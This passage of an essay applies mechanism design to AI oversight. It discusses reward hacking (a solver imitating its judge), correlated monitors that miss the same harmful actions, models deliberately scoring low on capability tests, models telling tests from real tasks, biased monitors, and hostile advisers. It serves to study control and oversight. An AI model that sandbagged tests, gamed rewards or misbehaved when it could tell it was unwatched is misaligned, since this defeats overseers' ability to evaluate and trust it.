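The best reserve is 0.5, which raises revenue from 0.333 to 0.417. A seller who wrongly chose 0.4 or 0.6 would still get at least 86 per cent of that gain, because revenue changes slowly near its maximum. Small errors like these do little harm, but only when bidders' values are spread out. If every bidder valued the object at 0.49, a seller who set a reserve of 0.5 would sell nothing.

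### Feedback, worst losses and exploitation

Three differences help explain why the lognormal assumption did so much better than the Gaussian copula, even though both were approximations.

| Case | When the error became visible | Worst loss from the error | Who could profit from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage ratings | After years, when house prices fell | Much of the value of "safe" securities | Issuers |
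| New Zealand's auctions | When the results came out | Nearly the full price of a licence | Winning bidders |
| Matching systems | Rarely, for any one applicant | A better place or a stipend | Usually nobody |
| Yahoo's reserve prices | During the experiment | Some unsold advertising | Advertisers, to a limited extent |

These few well-known cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that the profit to be made from an error matters more than the error's size. Yahoo's advertisers might have lowered their bids to bring down future reserves, but no single advertiser had much influence over any reserve. An issuer, by contrast, could study the rating model and then choose every loan in the pool and the boundary of every tranche.

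An AI model trained against a fixed reward is in a position like the issuer's, except that nobody has to look for the errors on purpose. Training reinforces any behavior that the reward model scores highly, even if the high score is a mistake, which is how the solver learned to impersonate its judge. Convenient assumptions are therefore most dangerous in whatever scores the agent during training.

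AI developers can get quick feedback more easily than rating agencies could. A developer can keep a control group, change a reward slightly and measure the result within days, much as Yahoo did. This works for common and reversible errors, such as an assistant that asks for approval too often. It works badly when an agent can recognise a test, or when the harm is so rare that years of good results, like those investors in mortgage securities had until 2007, provide little evidence about it.

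The arithmetic of tranches also applies to oversight. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of an agent's harmful actions, a developer who assumes their errors are independent will expect only 1 per cent to get past both. If the monitors are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, 10 per cent will get past both. Adding more copies would then lower the calculated risk without changing the actual risk.

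## What can robust mechanism design still guarantee, and at what cost?

A designer who cannot check an assumption can look for rules that work without it. *Robust mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies such rules. Its researchers consider a range of possible models of the agents instead of a single model, and they usually judge a mechanism by its worst result within that range.

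### Unknown beliefs

In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris studied a designer who knows nothing about what agents believe about one another. They proved that if she wants a particular outcome for each combination of the agents' preferences and information, she can get those outcomes under every possible belief only if honesty is an ex post equilibrium.

To see why, consider an agent that is certain of the other agents' types. Its expected payoff from honesty is its payoff in that one case, so honesty must be best there. Since the agent could be certain of any case, honesty must be best in all of them. Asking agents about their beliefs as well doesn't help, because the designer has already decided that the outcome won't depend on those beliefs. She may have more freedom if she accepts several outcomes for the same preferences. For example, if payments must sum to zero but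 she doesn't mind who pays, she may be able to adjust the payments to the agents' beliefs.

The earlier auction with side bets shows what this robustness costs the seller. Two bidders each value an object at 10 or 4, and their values match two times in three. With side bets, the seller earns 8 on average if she is right about the bidders' beliefs, but a bidder with value 4 who is slightly more pessimistic than she assumed stays away. The best auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy works as follows.

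| Reported values | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | coin toss | 10 |
| 10 and 4 | the bidder who reported 10 | 7 |
| 4 and 4 | coin toss | 4 |

A high bidder facing a low rival gains 3 by bidding honestly. Lying would give her an even chance of gaining 6, which is no better on average. The three cases are equally likely, so the seller averages 7. Doing without any knowledge of beliefs therefore costs the seller 1 of the 8 she could otherwise earn. A plain second-price auction, the simplest robust auction, averages only 6, so using it would cost her 1 more than robustness requires.

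### Are dominant strategies the best response to ignorance?

Even a more complicated auction cannot guarantee more than 7 for all beliefs the bidders might hold. If low bidders think their rival is equally likely to be high or low, and high bidders think there is a 2/3 chance that the rival is high, no auction can average more than 7. Chung and Ely proved a more general result in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms* (2007). They studied a seller who knows how bidders' values are distributed but not what the bidders believe, and showed that, under a regularity condition on the distribution, no auction guarantees more revenue than the best dominant-strategy auction.

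Börgers (2017) objected that the seller can sometimes earn more without risking anything. She can charge a fee for letting bidders who disagree bet against each other. Suppose one bidder thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a third bidder's value is high, and another thinks it is 40 per cent. Each stakes 1, and the winner gets back 1.80. The bidders expect to gain 0.26 and 0.08, and the seller keeps 0.20 whatever happens. The third bidder still has no reason to lie, because the bet doesn't affect what she pays.

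Letting bidders bet on each other's reports doesn't change an auction's worst-case revenue, because bidders who agree won't bet. Worst-case revenue alone therefore can't distinguish an auction from one that never earns less and sometimes earns more. For an AI developer, the extra revenue may not be worth having, because a bidder who has bet on another's report has a new reason to bribe that bidder to misreport.

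### Agents that need one another's information

Dominant strategies are hard to find when one agent's information affects another's payoff. In an earlier example of this kind, each agent had a single signal and honesty was still an ex post equilibrium. *The Limits of Ex Post Implementation* (2006), by Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, proved that this rarely holds when each agent's information has two or more parts, such as when an AI reviewing computer code knows both how likely a bug is and how much damage it would do. For almost all ways in which payoffs can depend on such information, a deterministic rule makes honesty an ex post equilibrium only if it always chooses the same outcome.

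Suppose the designer chooses between plans A and B using two agents' reports. For any given report from the other agent, an agent's own report can affect its payment only by changing which plan is chosen. Otherwise, among the reports that lead to the same plan, the agent would always give the one that pays most. Both agents must therefore be indifferent between the plans, after payments, at any point where the rule switches from A to B. When each agent has one signal, the designer can often choose payments that achieve this. With more signals, there are too many conditions for the payments to satisfy, except by coincidence.

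The theorem severely limits AI agents that pool evidence, but it assumes that payments depend only on reports and the chosen plan. If the designer later learns whether the plan worked, she can also use a proper scoring rule to pay agents for accurate predictions. Peer scoring avoids the limit by relying instead on what agents believe about one another.

### Small errors about beliefs

A designer usually knows something about agents' beliefs. In *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021) give each type a set of possible beliefs and require honesty to be best under every belief in the set. This is the ordinary Bayesian requirement when each set contains one belief, and it requires honesty to be best ex post when each set contains all beliefs.

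Their main example puts weight 1 − ε on the belief the designer expects and weight ε on any other belief at all. Honesty is then best if

margin for honesty under the expected belief ≥ ε/(1 − ε) × largest gain from lying in any single case

In the earlier peer-scoring example, an L-type's margin is 0.22. If its peer reports L, which the designer's list rules out, the L-type gains 1.11 by lying. The L-type therefore stays honest as long as ε is at most 1/6. An H-type can gain at most 0.22 by lying, so it stays honest as long as ε is at most 1/2.

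This tolerance can disappear when types vary continuously. A bidder who values an object at 0.800 loses almost nothing by claiming 0.801, which leaves no margin for error. Lopomo and colleagues study auctions in which a higher reported value never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. If the belief sets of neighbouring types overlap enough, which they do for any ε above zero in the main example, only those auctions that are incentive compatible ex post remain. Protecting against a tiny error then restricts the designer as much as protecting against complete ignorance. Lopomo and colleagues report that Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu used the same approach in 2012 to show that ex post implementation is generically impossible in this example too.

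These results require exact honesty. If reporting 0.801 instead of 0.800 does no harm, a designer could accept small lies between neighbouring types and use the earlier calculation to rule out large ones.

### Strategies that are obviously best

An agent may fail to recognise a dominant strategy. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative. The comparison covers the results still possible when the two strategies first require different choices.

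Bidding one's true value in a sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values the item at 80 gains nothing by bidding 80 if her rival bids more, but she gains 80 by bidding 90 if her rival bids zero. To see that bidding 80 is better, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

A clock auction with the same result passes this test. The price rises, each bidder stays in or leaves for good, and the last one left pays the price at which her final rival dropped out. For a bidder who values the item at 80, leaving when the price is 50 earns 0, while planning to leave at 80 earns at least 0. Above 80, staying in can only lose her money. Li found that people made fewer mistakes in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction.

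Fewer rules meet this standard. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) proved that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is obviously strategy-proof for applicants. A matching is stable if no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. So no version of deferred acceptance, under which many applicants misreport, is obviously strategy-proof in general.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves that standard truthful auctions fail for language models whose valuations depend on the prompt, and presents obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as a solution. Guo also measured how far four language models departed from a model of rational play in 2,500 games, but describes the figures as illustrative because they will change with each new model version.

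A clock auction could make one kind of instability worse. Suppose a model values an object at 80 nine times out of ten and at 60 otherwise, with a fresh draw for each prompt. In a sealed auction, it bids 80 in 90 per cent of cases. If the auctioneer asks it whether to stay in at every whole price from 61 to 79, it has to give the right answer 19 times in a row, which happens only 14 per cent of the time. Asking for one limit in advance and letting a simple program run the clock would avoid this, but it would turn the auction back into a sealed-bid one.

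### Unknown actions

The agent in a contract may also have options that the designer never considered. Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) studies a designer who knows one action the agent can take and nothing about the rest. Suppose the known action produces output worth 100 on average and costs the agent 25. The designer pays the agent a share α of the output. Unknown actions may have any nonnegative output and cost.

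The agent can always earn 100α − 25 by taking the known action. If it chooses another action with average output *y*, its pay α*y* must be at least that much, because its cost cannot be negative. Therefore

*y* ≥ 100 − 25/α

The designer keeps a share 1 − α, so she gets at least

(1 − α)(100 − 25/α) = 125 − 100α − 25/α

This is largest at α = ½, which guarantees her 25. The guarantee works because the agent can earn more only by producing more for the designer too.

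If the known action always produces exactly 100, no contract can guarantee the designer more than 25. Suppose a contract pays *w* for an output of 100 and nothing for an output of zero. The agent might also have a free action that produces 100 with probability just above (*w* − 25)/*w*, and zero otherwise. The agent would choose that action, leaving the designer with about (100 − *w*)(*w* − 25)/*w*. This is the same formula as before with *w* = 100α, so it never exceeds 25. Paying something for zero output only lowers the guarantee. Carroll proves that a linear contract also gives the best guarantee when output can take many values.

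If the designer knew the agent had no other actions, she could pay 26 for an output of 100 and keep 74. But if the agent also had a free action that succeeded 5 per cent of the time, it would earn 1.30 on average from that action and only 1 from the known one. It would therefore choose the free action, and the designer would average 3.70. The half share guarantees her an average of at least 25 whatever other actions the agent has, but she earns 24 less than she could have when the known action is the only one.

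Carroll's guarantee fails if an unknown action benefits the agent directly and causes damage. Suppose such an action gives the agent a private benefit of 60, and payments cannot fall below zero. Under the half share, the known action is worth 50 − 25 = 25 to the agent, so the agent takes the harmful action however large the damage. A share above 85 per cent would deter this action, but no share would deter one with a private benefit above 75.

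If the agent also had to pay for half of any damage, it would take the harmful action only when the damage was below 70, and the designer's share of the loss would be at most 35. So the possible loss is unlimited more because payments can't go below zero than because the action is unknown.

Developers can give an AI model negative rewards, and rewards don't come out of the output, so developers don't need to keep a share of it. Suppose each unit of output earns 10 units of reward and each unit of damage loses 10. Even with private benefits of up to 60, the same calculation gives a guaranteed average output of at least 100 − 85/10 = 91.5. But this guarantee depends on measuring output and damage accurately. Unmeasured damage doesn't lower the agent's reward, and the reward multiplies any error in the measured output by ten. A designer might want to limit the penalty when errors are heavy-tailed,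 but that brings the original problem back, because the agent has no reason to avoid damage beyond the limit. She may then need to restrict the agent's actions directly.

### Tests that an AI can fail on purpose

Developers often use tests to decide what a model may do. Bergemann and colleagues ask when such tests work if the designer knows neither the model's ability nor its bias. Their framework relies on the fact that a model can hide an ability it has during a test but cannot fake one it lacks.

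Return to the budget example, where the right amount θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and an AI with bias *b* wants to spend θ + *b*. Its ability *c* is the most it can spend, and the designer can set a lower cap, *a*. The cap takes effect whenever θ is above *a* − *b*. In those cases, the AI spends *a* whatever θ is, so the best cap equals the average θ among them:

*a* = (*a* − *b* + 1)/2, which gives *a* = 1 − *b*

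The designer therefore wants to give more biased models tighter caps, but she sees only test scores. Since a model can deliberately score lower, a lower score must never lead to a looser cap. The table compares two ways bias might change with ability.

| Ability | Bias, if abler models are less biased | Ideal cap | Bias, if abler models are more biased | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
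| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If more capable models are less biased, the ideal cap rises with ability. A model that underperforms only gets a tighter cap, so the designer does as well as if she knew its ability and bias. If more capable models are more biased, the strongest model does better by scoring 0.8 and getting a cap of 0.78. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can then do no better than set one cap for all models, which requires no tests. In this example, with abilities uniform between 0.5 and 1, the best common cap is about 0.75.

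The failure of testing does little harm here, because small errors in the cap barely change the user's loss. The average loss from the strongest model is 0.0547 with the common cap, 0.0540 with its ideal cap and 0.072 with no cap, so the common cap gives nearly all the protection of the ideal one. If bias rises with ability and then falls, the best policy gives models of middling ability the same cap and uses tests to identify the strongest models, which can safely have a looser one.

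Bergemann and colleagues also find that understanding an AI's bias better is worth more when the average bias is low. They measure understanding by how narrowly the possible biases are spread. Suppose a model's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its average. Replacing that model with one that certainly has the average bias cuts the user's loss by 0.0068 if the average is 0.1, but by only 0.0009 if it is 0.3.

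An interpretability tool might instead reveal which of the two biases an existing model has. The designer could then choose the right cap. This would save 0.0008 on average if the average bias is 0.1 and 0.0029 if it is 0.3. This reverses the ranking, so the conclusion applies to training methods that produce more predictable models but not necessarily to tools that inspect a finished model.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen also argue, in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, that standard alignment tests fall short if a model can tell it is being tested. They consider a designer who can simulate the task and prevent the AI from remembering whether it has faced the task before, so that it cannot tell a test from the real task. Suppose a misaligned AI would gain 10 by misbehaving in the real task and lose 2 if a test caught it. With nine indistinguishable tests for every real task, it expects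 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 from misbehaving, so it behaves. With only one test, it expects 4 and misbehaves. The calculation fails if the AI notices any reliable difference between the tests and the real task.

### Agents with opposite biases

A designer who cannot test for bias may be able to make two agents' biases cancel out. In a scheme that Bergemann and colleagues call *coupled rewards*, each agent sees θ and chooses a number, and the user wants both numbers to equal θ. The designer doesn't know the biases *b*₁ and *b*₂, but she knows exactly how they are related.

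The simplest relationship is that they are exactly opposite. The scheme then reduces to a penalty of *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)² on each agent, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the agents' choices. Each agent balances this penalty against its own preference, so

*a*₁ − θ = *b*₁ − *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

*a*₂ − θ = *b*₂ + *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

Adding the equations shows that the two errors always sum to *b*₁ + *b*₂. Subtracting them gives

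*a*₁ − *a*₂ = (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/(1 + 2*k*)

A large penalty therefore moves both choices toward θ plus the average bias. The average bias is zero if the biases are exactly opposite. This equilibrium is unique, unlike the honest equilibrium under peer scoring. The table shows the results for *k* = 4.5.

| Biases | First agent's error | Second agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
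| 0.3 and −0.2 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the biases are *e* = 0.1 away from being exact opposites. As the penalty grows, both errors approach *e*/2, or 0.05. The user's combined loss then approaches *e*²/2, so a small mismatch between the biases causes only a small loss.

In the last row, the agents already agree, so the penalty is zero. Two copies of one model would be in this position, and models from the same developer might be close to it. If the biases were independent, with mean zero and equal variances, a large penalty would halve each agent's average squared error. This is the usual benefit of averaging, and it doesn't require the designer to know how the biases are related. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to couple rewards when there is no exact relationship.

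### A monitor with its own bias

The designer might instead use a weaker AI as a monitor. In another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, the monitor knows the stronger agent's bias *b* but not θ, and has its own bias *w*. If the monitor may choose any reward for the stronger agent, it will make that agent spend θ + *w*, which gives the user a loss of *w*².

They construct a restricted menu of rewards that removes this loss without the designer knowing *w*. The monitor reports the stronger agent's bias, and the reward cancels the reported bias. The reward also makes two extreme actions attractive, one far above the normal range and one far below it, but only to an agent whose bias the monitor has misreported. A monitor that lies to shift spending slightly in its own favour therefore causes some extreme actions, and it loses far more from them than it gains from the shift. If the designer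 knows an upper limit on the size of *w*, she can make these actions extreme enough to keep every monitor within that limit honest, and the user loses nothing.

This protects against a biased monitor but not against one that makes mistakes. Suppose *w* is 0.1, the upper extreme action is 1.8, and the monitor underestimates the stronger agent's bias by 0.05. The agent then spends 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.95. The user's average loss is about 0.036, compared with 0.0225 if the monitor had chosen freely and made the same mistake. A designer would also have to permit actions she never wants anyone to take.

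### Relying on an AI that may be hostile

These schemes assume that the designer knows something about the AI's aims. When she doesn't, she may have to decide whether to use the AI at all. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every decision is rational only if the AI is almost perfectly aligned, but that delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational even if the AI is moderately misaligned. In the budget example, an agent with a bias of 0.2 does better than the fixed default when only the agent knows θ. Delegating would be a bad choice for budgets where the user already knows θ, because the agent would add bias and no information.

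*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers an AI that may be perfectly aligned or completely hostile. In one example, a doctor must decide which patients get a treatment. The treatment would help 4/9 of the patients, for a payoff of 1 each, and harm the rest, for a payoff of −1 each. She can fix the share of patients the AI treats and limit the data it sees. She weighs the best case against the worst, giving the worst case a weight of 5/8.

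| Data available to the AI | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 4/9 | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Cannot reveal that a patient's chance of benefit is below 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

With unlimited data, a hostile AI can pick only patients whom the treatment will harm. Fudenberg and Liang prove that every improvement in the best case then makes the worst case worse by at least as much, so this doctor should ignore the AI and treat nobody. Under the second policy, an aligned AI can still find patients who are certain to benefit, but a third of the patients a hostile AI picks will benefit too. Using the AI is now worthwhile as long as the weight on the worst case is below 3/4, instead of 1/2.

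They find that the best limits are always lopsided in this way. When a treatment is unlikely to help, the AI may see any evidence that the treatment will help a particular patient, but the doctor may withhold evidence that it will do harm. When the treatment is likely to help, the pattern reverses. A cautious doctor should rely on the AI only for groups of patients whose success rate is close to one half, where her own information is least useful.

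The limits are hard to enforce because a capable AI may infer withheld facts from the data it sees. The first version of *Friend or Foe* (2025) also leaves partly aligned AI and repeated decisions to future work.

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an AI that only gives advice. The AI reports its information truthfully with a known probability α, and otherwise says whatever will hurt the user most. They prove that the user should choose a *trust region* of beliefs, accept advice inside it, and treat more extreme advice as if it were on the boundary.

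Suppose an adviser reports the probability that a claim is true, and an honest adviser's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The user gives her own probability and loses the squared difference between it and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations for this case gives the following trust regions.

| Probability that the adviser is aligned | Trust region |
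|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0.50 only, so the user ignores the advice |
| 60% | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.08 to 0.92 |

If the adviser has a 90 per cent chance of being honest, then in about 21 per cent of all cases an honest adviser gives an answer below 0.24, and those answers average 0.12. In another 5 per cent of all cases, a hostile adviser gives such an answer when the correct probability averages 0.75. The weighted average of 0.12 and 0.75 is 0.24, so the user is right to treat any answer below 0.24 as if it were 0.24.

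If the user has only two actions and no information of her own, partial trust is no longer useful, and she should either follow all the advice or ignore it. For the earlier action worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −3 otherwise, she should follow the advice only if α is above 1.6/2.2, or about 73 per cent. In the off-switch game, a robot with the same belief deferred only if the human's error rate was below 27 per cent. The two conditions are the same because a hostile adviser always gives the wrong answer.

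Even an unreliable adviser can be useful when there are many possibilities. Suppose one of ten equally likely parts of a machine has failed, and the adviser knows which. If the adviser is truthful 20 per cent of the time, the part it names will be the failed one at least 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a guess. In general, a hostile adviser can make the advice worthless only if α, the probability that the adviser is truthful, is at most 1/k, where k is between 2 and the number of possible states and depends on what the adviser knows.

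Dworczak and Smolin take α as known, which is a strong assumption about an AI that might hide its aims. The trust region leaves some room for error in α. In the example with probabilities, a user who sets the region for an α of 90 per cent still does better than one who ignores the adviser if the true α is above about 73 per cent. A user who takes all advice at face value needs α to be above 86 per cent.
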